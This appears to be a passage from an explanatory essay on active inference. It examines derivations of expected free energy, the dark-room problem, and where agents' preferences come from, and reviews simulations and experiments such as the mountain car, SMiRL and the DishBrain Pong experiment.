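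In perception, shifting the estimate away from the prior adds complexity, which raises free energy, but an expected shift of this kind lowers expected free energy. There may be good reasons to want an agent that seeks out observations that change its mind, but an agent that only minimises free energy, as the principle describes it, has no reason to seek them.

**From the physics of paths.** Another approach starts from the random dynamical systems of the earlier version of the theory. Friston claimed in 2019 that expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprisal of a system's future internal and active states. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) works with whole paths. Let α be a path of the internal and active states. By the ordinary rules of probability, its surprisal satisfies

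−ln p(α) = G(α) + S(α | rest) − S(senses | rest).

Here G(α), the expected free energy, is the risk plus the ambiguity, with the system's usual sensory paths in place of preferences. S(α | rest) is the average surprisal of α once we know the external and sensory paths, and S(senses | rest) is the average surprisal of the sensory path once we know the external path and α. If these two S terms cancel, expected free energy equals the surprisal of α, and the system takes paths with low expected free energy more often than paths with high expected free energy.

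This is the most direct link to the principle, but its conditions are restrictive. Friston and colleagues published a related derivation in 2022 which, as Champion and colleagues summarise it, requires vanishingly small random fluctuations and minimal uncertainty in sensing. Under those conditions, the part of the score that deals with unclear observations (ambiguity) is redundant. Friston and colleagues keep it in applications so that simulated agents will seek out unambiguous situations.

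The derivation also doesn't treat preferences separately, since the preferred observations are just those the system usually has. The agent in the food example doesn't fit this description. It prefers to get food 90% of the time but gets it only 66% of the time, because it chooses A with probability 0.73. For an agent that did fit, the scores would only reproduce the usual behaviour they were computed from, much as value did in Friston and Ao's account.

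*Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, compares four formulas for expected free energy. The formulas don't always agree, though researchers often use them interchangeably. Two are the forms derived above, which use preferences over observations. The other two use preferences over hidden states, and one of these is risk over states plus ambiguity.

Champion and colleagues show that this requires the preferences to share the likelihood of the agent's model, which makes some preferences impossible. If a food sensor is right 60% of the time, it reports food only 60% of the time even when food is always present. A preference for reports of food 80% of the time corresponds to no preference over states, because solving for one gives a probability of 2 for food and −1 for no food.

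They leave open whether agents that use different formulas would behave differently, but a simple example shows that they can. With the same unreliable sensor, an agent that prefers actual food with probability 0.9 prefers reports of food with probability 0.58. Suppose it must choose between policy C, which always yields food, and a policy that yields food 75% of the time. Ambiguity is the same for both, so the choice depends on risk. The risk over states is 0.105 for C and 0.092 for the other policy, so an agent that minimizes it chooses the other policy. The risk over observations is 0.0008 for C and 0.0018 for the other policy, so an agent that minimizes that instead chooses C.

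It therefore matters which formula has a justification. Champion and colleagues report one for risk over states plus ambiguity, but it assumes that the agent will reach its preferred distribution of states at some future time. They know of no rigorous justification for risk over observations plus ambiguity, the version from which one can recover all four formulas.

In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) prove that minimising ordinary variational free energy leads to planning with expected free energy if the model contains some extra priors. Besides a preference prior over states, they add "epistemic priors". One favours plans whose outcomes are uncertain, another favours states with predictable observations, and a third favours observations that would teach the agent about its model's parameters. The free energy then splits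 into the expected free energy of the agent's plans and a complexity term.

In the food example, only the first of the epistemic priors makes a difference. It gives policy B a probability of 0.53 and policy A 0.47, because B's outcome is less certain. The preferences favour A by 3 to 1 if we hold the agent's predictions fixed. Together, this prior and the preferences give odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of A, or a probability of 0.73, the same as before.

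This result is useful because it lets engineers plan with standard inference algorithms and shows what must be added to ordinary free energy to get the familiar score. But Nuijten and colleagues choose the extra priors to produce that score. These priors are also unusual because they depend on the agent's current posterior and change as inference proceeds. The proof does not explain why an agent should favour uncertain outcomes.

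The score follows from free energy minimisation given any one of several assumptions: a belief about one's own policies, a modified entropy, negligible noise or a special set of priors. None of these is part of the claim that persisting systems keep their sensory states unsurprising. This may not matter much to a modeller, who can justify a postulate by showing that it predicts behaviour, but it matters a good deal to anyone who hoped to derive an agent's policy from its existence alone.

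### Rewards, and control as inference

Expected free energy is closely related to more familiar ways of choosing actions. Sweeney and colleagues show that a preference distribution is equivalent to a utility function, u(o) = ln p\*(o). If an agent prefers food with probability 0.9, food has a utility of −0.11 and no food has a utility of −2.30, and only the difference of 2.20 matters. Conversely, one can turn any reward function into preferences by making each outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

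Control as inference also uses exponentials of reward. It treats a good outcome as already observed and infers which actions would have led to it. Nuijten and colleagues point out that this can make an agent too optimistic. In the food example, such an agent believes that policy A would yield food with probability 0.97 rather than 0.8, because it has assumed a good outcome. Later versions correct for this.

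Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable. The resulting policy is a softmax over expected reward, and with a non-uniform reference policy it has the same form as the active inference rule with a habit prior. According to Sweeney and colleagues, this correspondence holds only if one identifies expected reward with negative expected free energy.

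The table compares the rules under the same preferences and a precision of 1. Policy C is the one that always yields food.

| Rule | Probability of A when the choice is A or B | Probability of C when the choice is A or C |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Simplest form of control as inference | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Expected free energy | 0.73 | 0.48 |

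The rules mostly lead to the same choices, and an experimenter who saw only choices between A and B would need a lot of data to tell the last three apart. Only the agent that uses expected free energy ever leans away from food it is certain to get, because it has nothing to learn from a certain outcome.

Changing the scale of the rewards can also change this agent's choice. If the reward for food doubles from 2.20 to 4.39, the preference for food rises from 0.9 to 0.988. Policy C then scores 0.01, lower than policy A's 0.39, so the agent now favours C. The reward maximiser chooses C either way. In active inference, the size of a reward determines its weight relative to information as well as to other rewards.

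We could give a reinforcement learning agent the same behaviour by adding a bonus for information gain to its reward, and researchers in that field have used such bonuses for many years. The two approaches then differ mostly in how they set the value of learning relative to reward. In reinforcement learning, the designer has to specify this value as well as the rewards. Active inference sets it by measuring learning and reward in the same units, which is tidy, but it is not obvious that a hungry animal would trade them one for one.

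### Who writes the list of policies?

The scheme explains neither the preferences nor the candidate policies it takes as inputs. Parr and Friston wrote down ten policies for the T-maze. Other models generate every possible sequence of actions, but the modeller still chooses the actions and how many steps ahead the agent looks. Champion and colleagues note that the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Four actions over ten steps give more than a million sequences, so practical programs search only some of them, and the search method affects which ones they find.

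In the two papers from 2026, the generative model includes a prior over action sequences, which determines the allowed plans. A sequence with a prior probability of zero stays at zero however good its score, because the softmax rule multiplies the two.

Suppose the woman in the cabin has two candidate policies, staying by the fire and going out for wood. Her preference for 37 °C can explain why she goes out, but she can't choose to burn the furniture, which would also keep her warm, unless that is on the list of candidates. Learning a habit won't add it to the list, because habit learning only shifts probability between sequences she has already tried.

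## Where do an agent's preferred outcomes come from?

The woman in the cabin fetches wood because her preferences give a body temperature of 37 °C a high probability. An agent without such preferences that only minimises surprisal should apparently find an empty, silent, dark room and stay there, since such a room is about as predictable as a place can be. This is the dark-room problem, and the attempts to solve it show what the theory has to assume about an agent's needs.

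### Leaving the dark room

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel answered in 2009 that staying in the dark room soon leads to dehydration and low blood sugar, which are surprising states. Friston, Thornton and Clark returned to the puzzle in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. They replied that a state's surprisal depends on the kind of creature in it. People do not expect to spend their lives in dark rooms, but a bat might, as *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out.

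*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains the reply by distinguishing the entropy of an agent's states from their long-run average surprisal under a given model. Suppose a woman's model gives a probability of 0.001 to sitting in a dark, silent room and divides the rest evenly among 100 ordinary scenes. If she stays in the room, her observations never vary, so their entropy is 0, but each has a surprisal of 6.9. If she goes about her life and meets the 100 scenes equally often, both the entropy and the average surprisal are 4.6. She therefore leaves the room if she minimizes average surprisal, even though her observations outside are more varied.

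The reply works only because her model gives the dark room a probability of 0.001. If the probability were 0.999, staying would have a surprisal of 0.001 nats and she would never leave.

The philosopher Colin Klein objects that hunger doesn't help either. Sun and Firestone quote him as writing, in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". Someone lying in a dark room can accurately predict that she will get hungrier and then die. Suppose that a person who was very hungry an hour ago and hasn't eaten has a 0.98 probability of still being very hungry. Given the previous hour, her hunger has a surprisal of 0.02. But if she is very hungry for 1% of her life, its surprisal under her lifetime density is 4.6. The 2009 answer depends on the second figure, so it requires a standard that stays fixed while she starves.

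In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) argue that saying people leave dark rooms because they predict they will leave is either false, because people make no such predictions, or trivially true, because we could explain anything that way. We could say that people dance because they predict they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied that "reinforcement", used this way, explains nothing.

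The dilemma is serious for dancing but less so for body temperature. We can measure the blood temperature at which someone starts to shiver and use it to predict what she will do in a cold room, and the prediction could be wrong.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) instead argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimises expected free energy will leave because it is curious. This is true of the agents in the previous section, whose scores include information gain. But curiosity alone would send a starving animal to an unexplored cave rather than to a familiar berry bush, where it has nothing left to learn. To explain why it goes to the bush, we need a preference for food.

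### Set points in the body

The most natural source for such a preference is physiology. Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, identify an organism's attracting states with the conditions under which its body keeps working. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, likewise treats preferences as a model of homeostatic set points, the values a body regulates itself towards. He calls them "built in" and says they work much like a reward in computer models.

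Buckley and colleagues' simulated organism moves to a place at its desired temperature. But the modellers supplied that temperature, as they would have to for any simulated body. In a real body, we can at least look for the mechanism that holds the set point.

An agent's set point can differ from the state it is in most often. A woman whose temperature is rising with a fever may shiver at 38 °C, although that is far above her usual temperature. If her preferences came from her long-run density, she should be trying to cool down. But the fever has raised her set point, so her body reacts as if 38 °C were too cold. If preferences come from set points, they can therefore change within hours, while a density built up over months barely changes in that time.

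Set points account for shivering and thirst, but not obviously for giving to charity. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply to Sun and Firestone that some homeostatic predictions are innate, and that people acquire other goals by repeating actions until they become habits, or by adopting the expectations of parents and peers. They also say that once we have defined an organism and its niche, and so its initial expectations about the states it should inhabit, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. This makes the theory testable, as they claim, but we have to supply the initial expectations.

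Kiefer discusses one attempt to do without preferred outcomes. Under the maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to take as many different actions and visit as many different states as it can over the long run. It avoids death because a dead agent has no more actions to choose from. Suppose a creature has two safe actions and one that kills it, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If it chooses evenly between the safe actions, the entropy of its choices is 0.69 per step, for a weighted total of 6.9. Choosing evenly among all three raises the entropy to 1.10 per step, but the creature then has only a two-thirds chance of surviving each step, so its expected total is 2.7.

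This gives the creature something like a preference for staying alive, and perhaps for eating, without anyone specifying it. However, Kiefer argues that a "survival instinct" is already implicit in how the method divides the world into actions and states. The modeller has to decide that a dead body has no actions, while a live one has several.

### Goals that a modeller writes down

In most simulations, the modeller chooses the agent's preferences. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) describes an agent that tends to get stuck in parts of a maze that look close to the exit. When the researchers gave every position in the maze a high, medium or low preference, the agent did better with less planning. The method is useful, but some of the improvement came from what the researchers knew about the maze.

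Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) note in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers had paid hardly any attention to how to specify preferences, and they compare four ways of doing so. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. They could see where they were, but had to learn what their actions did and had no record of which actions they had taken. Each agent had 200 episodes of five time steps. With four possible actions, it had 256 policies, or sequences of four moves, to consider. Only six of these reach the goal, by moving right twice and down twice in some order.

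The preferences differed in two ways. A *hard* goal puts nearly all the probability on one cell, while a *soft* goal spreads it over several cells according to their distance from the goal. With *goal shaping*, the agent has a separate preference distribution for each time step, which gives it a series of intermediate goals. Without shaping, the same distribution applies at every step. Torresan and colleagues ran ten agents of each kind.

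| Preferences | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hard goals with shaping | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft goals with shaping | Slower learning, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft goals without shaping | A sharp drop in success around episode 50, then a recovery; at the goal 15% of the time |
| Hard goals without shaping | A smaller drop around episode 50; at the goal 14.2% of the time |

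If the last two percentages are shares of all time steps, the maximum is 20%, because an agent can arrive only on the last of its five steps. Both kinds of agent would then have succeeded in nearly three quarters of their episodes. With ten agents of each kind, the small difference between 15% and 14.2% is weak evidence that soft goals are better without shaping.

The agents without shaping also sometimes gave higher probabilities to policies that fail than to policies that reach the goal. Torresan and colleagues attribute this to how risk compares predicted outcomes with preferred ones. When an agent has rarely tried a policy, its predictions for that policy are spread over many cells, and a spread-out prediction is closer to a sharply peaked preference than a confident prediction of the wrong cell is.

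A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the preference distribution gives 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each of the other eight cells. The risk is 0.08 for a confident prediction of the goal, 4.61 for a confident prediction of any other cell, and 1.91 for a prediction spread evenly over all nine cells. A familiar route that passes through three other cells before reaching the goal has a total risk of 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9. A four-step policy the agent knows nothing about has a total risk of 4 × 1.91 = 7.6, so it scores much better. With shaping, each cell on the familiar route is the preferred one when the agent gets there, so the route's total risk falls to 4 × 0.08 = 0.3.

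The agents mostly reached the goal anyway, because they added up the probabilities of all the policies that specified each action and took the action with the highest total. Through their mistakes, agents without shaping eventually found all six routes and learned more about what their actions did, while those with shaping mostly kept to one route. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the agents without shaping might therefore cope better if something blocked a route, although they did not test this.

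The agents did best when their preferences specified the most about the solution. With hard goals and shaping, the modeller specifies which cell the agent should be in at every step, and the agent only has to learn which actions will take it there. Torresan and colleagues compare choosing a preference distribution to designing a reward function, and say that goal-directed behaviour does not emerge from free energy minimisation alone. Their experiment supports that claim, at least for agents of this kind.

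### Preferences learned from the agent's own history

An agent could instead learn what to prefer by recording what usually happens to it. Ovalle and Lucas (2020) tried this in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* with Flappy Bird, a video game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The bird falls unless it flaps, so doing nothing soon ends the game. Ovalle and Lucas withheld the game's usual reward for passing each gap. Their agent received the positions of the bird and the pipes, and a signal that was 1 during play and 0 once the game ended.

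The signal had no value attached to it. The agent estimated how often it was 1, used this estimate as its preference distribution, and chose actions with low expected free energy. At first the agent lasted roughly 19 to 62 time steps, long enough to record many 1s and few 0s. If it recorded forty 1s followed by a single 0, for example, its preference for 1 would be 40/41, or 0.976, and the surprisal would be 3.7 for 0 and 0.02 for 1. As the agent learned how the game worked, it got better at keeping the signal at 1, which strengthened the preference further.

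This is the best example here of a preference that nobody wrote down as a number. It works because an agent has to be alive before it can die, so its early records favour being alive. But Ovalle and Lucas chose the signal and assumed that the agent could measure it. If they had chosen a signal for falling instead, and an untrained bird spent most of its short life falling, the same rule would have taught it to prefer falling. They acknowledge that it is uncertain how to define an agent's internal states, and say that how attracting states arise is less well understood than how an agent keeps to them.

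### Preferences inferred from an expert

Another option is to copy the preferences of someone who already performs the task well. Torresan and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Shin, Kim and Hwang on learning prior preferences from experts. Its title describes this as designing a reward.

Suppose an expert in the nine-cell grid always goes right twice and then down twice, and a learner watches ten episodes. If the learner counts how often the expert is in each cell, it assigns a preference of 0.2 to each of the five cells on the route, so it prefers the starting corner as much as the goal. If it counts separately for each time step, it gets a sequence of hard goals, the combination that worked best for Torresan and colleagues. But the learner has then copied a route, and may not know what to do if something blocks it. To infer that only the last cell matters, it needs an assumption about why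 the expert went through the others.

Even a perfect method would explain only how a preference passes from the expert to the learner, not where the expert got it.

### An animal that has learned to expect hunger

Proponents of active inference often use "expected" and "preferred" interchangeably. This may do little harm for a healthy animal in a stable environment, but the two differ in a long famine. Suppose an animal learns its preferences by counting days, and starts with the equivalent of nine well-fed days and one hungry day, so that it prefers being fed with probability 0.9. After 30 hungry days the counts are 9 and 31, and the probability of being fed has fallen to 0.225. Hunger now has a lower surprisal (0.25) than food (1.49), so if preferences are just expectations, the animal should prefer to be hungry.

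Real animals do not lose their preference for food in this way, so something must protect that preference from learning. A very strong prior might do this. If the animal starts with counts of 900 and 100, a month of hunger lowers the preference only from 0.9 to 0.874. But an animal that updates all its expectations this slowly would hardly notice that food had become scarce, and would keep searching places that had been empty for weeks. It needs to learn quickly that it will probably be hungry tomorrow, but keep wanting food as much as before.

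*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) draws the usual distinction between beliefs, which track what is probable, and desires, which track what is valuable to the agent. An agent does well to change its beliefs to fit the world, and to change the world to fit its desires. Theories that explain all behaviour through predictions give both roles to the same state. Van de Cruys et al. accept this and write that there is "no essential difference" between beliefs and desires.

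On this account, the animal's behaviour depends on precision, the weight an expectation or a sensory signal carries. If an expectation of adequate glucose has very high precision, it can last through a famine, and the animal acts to reduce the mismatch instead of revising the expectation. Whether a prediction works as a belief or a goal is therefore a matter of degree and can change. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics may work hard to make it true, or may find that she isn't and revise her expectation.

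Yon and colleagues object that precision is zero-sum, because giving more weight to an expectation means giving less to the evidence against it. A single number therefore cannot represent both how much glucose an animal has and how much it needs. Suppose the animal expects a glucose level of 5, its senses report 3, and its estimate is a weighted average of the two. If the expectation has nine times the weight of the senses, the estimate is 4.8. This leaves a large gap of 1.8 between the estimate and the sensed level, which action can close, but the animal barely registers that its glucose is low. With the weights reversed, the estimate is a more accurate 3.2, but the gap is only 0.2, so the animal has little reason to eat.

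Yon and colleagues give a similar example about reaching for a mug. If a prediction that the hand is already at the mug drives the movement, the brain has to give less weight to the evidence that the hand is somewhere else. But people can monitor their hands as they reach, and correct the movement if something disturbs it. Addiction is another difficulty, since some people feel compelled to take a drug they no longer expect to enjoy. They accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish belief from desire, but they do not think this can be true of all levels.

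A prediction that nothing can revise would also be too rigid. Sun and Firestone, drawing on Klein, point out that thirsty people sometimes refuse to drink because the water is unsafe, or because they are fasting or on hunger strike. We could add these exceptions to the prediction, but some of them, such as religious fasts, have to be learned. Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that a hunger striker's ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than those about her body. This seems a reasonable description, but to predict who will go on hunger strike, we would need to know where the precisions come from, just as we did with the preferences.

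*Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) builds on a similar idea and calls predictions that take priority over others "first priors".

The discrete models in the previous section mostly avoid the problem of one state serving as both prediction and preference, because they represent the two separately. A starving animal can then predict hunger and prefer food at the same time. But although the preference distribution is still called an expectation, it behaves like a desire, because it doesn't track what is probable and doesn't change as the agent learns about the world.

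Kiefer argues that a separate preference distribution is not fundamental to active inference. In one formulation, the preferences come from the same model the agent uses for prediction, averaged over its possible actions. This is simpler, but in a long famine nearly every action leads to hunger. Once the model has learned this, the average also predicts hunger, which again implies that the animal prefers to starve.

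### Can one trade costs for priors?

Friston, Adams and Montague used the complete class theorem to support replacing costs with priors. Under this theorem, every sensible pattern of choice is consistent with some pair of a prior and a cost function, so perhaps it doesn't matter whether we call an animal's need for food a desire or an expectation.

The exchange works because a decision depends only on the products of probabilities and losses. If we double the probability of a state relative to the others and halve the loss from every mistake in that state, the agent makes the same decisions. Suppose there is food outside an animal's burrow with probability 0.2. The animal loses 10 if it stays in when there is food, and 1 if it goes out when there is none. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for staying in and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for going out, so the animal goes out. A second animal, which loses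 1 from either mistake, has the same ratio of expected losses if it gives food a probability of 0.71. It also goes out, but because it is optimistic about finding food rather than because missing a meal would be especially bad.

The two animals behave differently once they start to learn. If both observe for long enough to learn that there is food on one day in five, the first still goes out. The second has an expected loss of 0.2 for staying in and 0.8 for going out, so it stays in and starves. To keep behaving like the first animal, it would have to raise its estimate again every day after learning the true frequency. The theorem lets us describe the need for food as a prior, but something still has to keep experience from changing that prior.

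The theorem also doesn't explain where the prior or the cost came from. It applies to any decision rule that no other rule beats in every situation, and "always stay in" qualifies because it does better than going out when there is no food. Staying in is optimal for an animal that is certain there is never any food, and also for one that loses nothing by missing a meal. The theorem therefore applies both to an animal that starves in its burrow and to one that feeds itself, and gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

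Statisticians who use the theorem have the same problem. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) traces early forms of the theorem to work by Erich Lehmann in 1947 and Abraham Wald in 1950, and notes that conclusions can be highly sensitive to the prior. It describes several ways to choose a prior, such as taking the one least favourable to the decision-maker. These could help a statistician, but they do not explain how the first animal came to lose ten times as much from a missed meal as from a wasted trip.

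## What happens in simulations and experiments where surprise replaces reward?

The complete class theorem doesn't explain how an animal came by its prior. In a simulation or laboratory experiment, we can check where the prior came from, because someone wrote the program or built the apparatus. Researchers have built several systems that are supposed to reduce surprise without being rewarded for success at a task, including simulated cars, agents that play video games, and living neurons in a dish. Most of them behave in ways that look competent, and in each case we can trace what made that behavior the competent thing to do.

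### A car that learned where it would end up

Friston and colleagues tested their 2009 proposal on the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has to park on the hill to its right, at position x = 1. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so an agent that always moves towards its goal will fail. The car has to reverse up the opposite hill first to gain enough momentum.

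Friston and colleagues first added an artificial force to the car's environment that depended on the car's position and velocity. They chose a target density, a bell curve centred on a car at rest at x = 1, and adjusted the force until the stationary density of a driverless car came close to it. To find the stationary density for each setting, they ran the Fokker-Planck equation until the density stopped changing. With the adjusted force, a driverless car that starts in the valley rolls up the opposite hill, comes back and stops at x = 1.

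Next, Friston and colleagues put an agent in the tuned world for 16 trials of 32 seconds, with its controls switched off. On each trial a random push knocked the car out of its parking place, and the artificial force brought it back. The agent already had the right form of the equation of motion, so it only had to estimate the parameters. By the end its estimates were roughly the values they had used, and it expected the world to carry it to x = 1.

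Finally, they removed the artificial force, stopped the agent's learning and switched on its controls. The car no longer moved as the agent expected, so the agent used the engine to produce the motion it expected. It backed up the opposite hill, gathered speed, climbed to the parking place and kept pushing gently to avoid sliding back. A simulated wind had little effect, because the agent did not expect it and used the engine to cancel it out.

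Friston and colleagues also reduced the precision of the agent's expectations about its own motion. At first the car rocked for longer than necessary before it climbed. With less precision it kept rocking at the bottom of the valley, and with less still it stopped driving and moved only under gravity. This shows that the agent's expectations drive the car's movement. They compare the effect to the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease, and suggest that dopamine might encode precision.

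Friston and colleagues say they solved the problem in a handful of trials without reward or a value function. The agent used neither, but every trial demonstrated the answer, so it is unsurprising that it learned quickly. A fair comparison would give a reinforcement learning agent the same demonstrations. Friston and colleagues anticipate the objection, granting that someone could say "we have done all the hard work in creating a controlled environment". They answer that the agent still never has to optimise a policy, because "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent".

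This answer shows that the goal came from Friston and colleagues, who tuned the world in which the agent learned. If they had tuned it around some other place where the engine could hold the car, the same agent would have learned to park there. They add that in nature there is no desired density, only the states that an agent can frequent. But then an animal has no tuned world to learn from, unless something acts as the instructor. A parent that leads its young to water might do so, but then the parent already has the policy.

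### A car that expected to slow down in the right place

Friston and Ao returned to the same car without the training. Their agent starts with a cost function,

c(x) = 1 − 32 exp(−64(x − 1)²).

The cost is −31 at x = 1, crosses zero at about 0.77 and 1.23, and is almost exactly 1 everywhere else. Friction in the agent's model is this cost with its sign reversed. Friston and Ao derive a different cost from value. The model therefore predicts a friction of 31 at the parking place and −1 in the rest of the landscape, where negative friction should amplify any movement. The real friction is 1/8 everywhere.

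Away from the target, the agent expects its velocity v to add v to its acceleration, but the real friction subtracts v/8. The engine supplies the difference, 1.125v, up to its limit, so the agent pushes in whichever direction the car is already moving. The car's swings grow until one carries it to the target, where the agent expects to slow down sharply and uses the engine to brake. It reaches the target on its first attempt and from several starting points. Friston and Ao compute no value function, though they assume the agent has already learned the shape of the landscape.

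This is a stronger result than the earlier one, because nobody shows the agent the detour and the cost function marks only the destination. But the equation of motion into which Friston and Ao put the cost also contains a strategy, which is to build up speed everywhere except at the goal. That strategy happens to suit a weak car between two hills, but it would suit a car beside a cliff much less well. A reinforcement learning agent rewarded only at x = 1 would have to discover the detour and would probably need many more trials, but its designer would not have to know what kind of movement the problem requires. Friston and Ao concede that their scheme is less efficient at keeping the accumulated cost low.

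In a second simulation, Friston and Ao let satiety switch the cost on and off. When satiety is high, the cost is −1 everywhere, so the agent expects a friction of 1 and the car settles in the valley. Satiety decays there until the parking place becomes attractive again. The car then returns to the parking place, stays until it is sated, and rolls back down. This cycle resembles that of an animal that eats, rests and gets hungry again, and it shows that active inference can produce more than movement to a fixed point. Friston and Ao still decided what would satisfy the car, by writing a 1 inside the exponential.

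### Agents that try to see familiar things

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, trained agents to play games and keep their balance without anyone specifying a target. During an episode, such as one game of Tetris, the agent fits a probability density to the states it has seen so far in that episode. Its reward for reaching a new state is the logarithm of that state's probability under the density, so familiar states bring more reward than strange ones. The density starts afresh with each episode, but the policy, here a map from states to actions, carries over and improves. The policy also takes the current density as an input, since what counts as familiar changes during play.

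The agent tries to maximise the total of these rewards, so it can accept a surprise now to make the future more predictable. Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that builds a shelter against changeable weather. Suppose there are eight equally common kinds of weather, and the robot counts the hours it spends in each and indoors, starting every count at one. After ten hours outside, another hour there has an average surprisal of about 2.15. The first hour indoors has a surprisal of 2.94, because the robot has never been there, so a robot that looked only one hour ahead would stay outside. If it stays indoors, the surprisal falls to 2.30 in the second hour, 1.95 in the third and 1.03 in the tenth.

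The agents use standard reinforcement learning algorithms to take future surprisal into account. In the video games, Berseth and colleagues used an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, the kind of computation Friston and colleagues had hoped to make unnecessary. The reward is now based on surprisal, but most of the reinforcement learning method is unchanged.

After 3,000 rounds of training in Tetris, the agent played almost perfectly and did not die, matching an agent that received the game's own penalty for dying. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, one on a treadmill learned to jump forward, and one on a pedestal learned to stay up while random forces and flying objects hit it. Berseth and colleagues averaged the game results over 6 random seeds and the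 humanoid results over 12. For comparison, they also trained agents to seek novelty. These agents piled up new patterns of blocks in Tetris, and the humanoids among them jumped off the cliff and the pedestal.

The agents did not always explore enough to find the most predictable places. In one maze, the agent could escape pursuing enemies by reaching a safe room through doors whose positions changed between episodes. It did not reach the room by minimising surprise alone, but when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting new states, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on for much less later. The humanoid on the treadmill also needed a novelty bonus to learn to walk well. An agent that minimises surprise may therefore need a separate incentive to explore, which the information term provides in expected free energy.

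### Why the games had to be unstable

If a Tetris player does nothing useful, the blocks pile up into arrangements the player has not seen before. To keep the board looking familiar, the player has to clear rows, which is also how to survive. Berseth and colleagues deliberately chose unstable tasks, in which disruptive things happen even if the agent does nothing. In a stable environment, an agent could keep its surprisal low by standing still, which is the dark room problem again.

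They measured each game's instability by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visit. They subtracted the entropy under random play from the entropy under an agent that seeks novelty and from the entropy under one that avoids surprise, then added the two differences. A strongly negative sum indicates an unstable game, because disorder arises on its own and removing it takes skill.

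| Game | Novelty-seeking agent | Surprise-minimising agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, defending a line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, taking cover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In Tetris, a novelty-seeking agent finds hardly more novelty than random play does. In Berzerk, an old arcade game, it finds much more, and the surprise minimiser has little disorder to remove. Berseth and colleagues expect their method to do badly on most Atari games, where the sum is not clearly negative.

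The method therefore works when failure looks less familiar to the agent than success. That is true of Tetris and of falling off a pedestal, and presumably of many ways an animal can die. But if winning a game led to a new level with new scenery, and losing led back to the opening screen, an agent that seeks familiar observations should learn to lose.

Berseth and colleagues point out that the choice of which observations to include also affects what surprises the agent, and suggest that designers could specify tasks this way instead of writing rewards. For example, the humanoid would have no reason to keep its feet still if its density covered only the height of its head. The designer's preferences can thus enter through the choice of what the agent tracks, where they are harder to notice than in a reward function.

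They also showed that a designer can control the result directly by choosing the starting density. When they started the Tetris agent's density from a picture of a board with the blocks arranged in a box or a checkerboard, the agent built towards that pattern. It still followed the same rule, to reach states that are probable under its density, but it was no longer trying to clear the board.

Later work has used surprisal alongside an ordinary reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds it to a reward for managing energy demand, with a weight of about 0.12 that the researchers found by trial. Energy use became more regular than with the same algorithm without the surprisal term, and the agent settled on a more stable policy. This seems a sensible use of surprisal, because the energy reward specifies what the users want and the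 extra term discourages erratic ways of getting it.

### Neurons that play Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, the best-known experiment with living tissue, in which cortical neurons were connected to a simplified version of Pong. The neurons, taken from mouse embryos or derived from human stem cells, grew on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position through the location and rate of their pulses. The culture's activity in two other sets of regions moved the paddle up or down. Kagan and colleagues fixed these regions in advance, so nothing built into a culture favoured firing in the right one.

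The feedback was based on active inference. If neurons act to keep their input predictable, they should learn to avoid whatever makes it unpredictable. The culture therefore received no conventional reward such as food, juice or dopamine. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same brief signal at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received unpredictable stimulation at 5 pulses per second for four seconds, and the ball then restarted in a random direction.

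Kagan and colleagues compared the average rally length, the number of hits per miss, in the first five minutes of each session with that in the following fifteen. They ran 101 sessions with 9 mouse cultures and 138 with 11 human ones. The controls were 80 sessions on chips with no cells, 42 in which living cultures moved the paddle but received no information about the game, and 38 in which random noise drove a simulated paddle. Rallies got longer only in the mouse and human cultures that played the game, and in the later period both did better than all the controls. These cultures also missed fewer serves. Kidney-derived cells that do not fire showed no learning.

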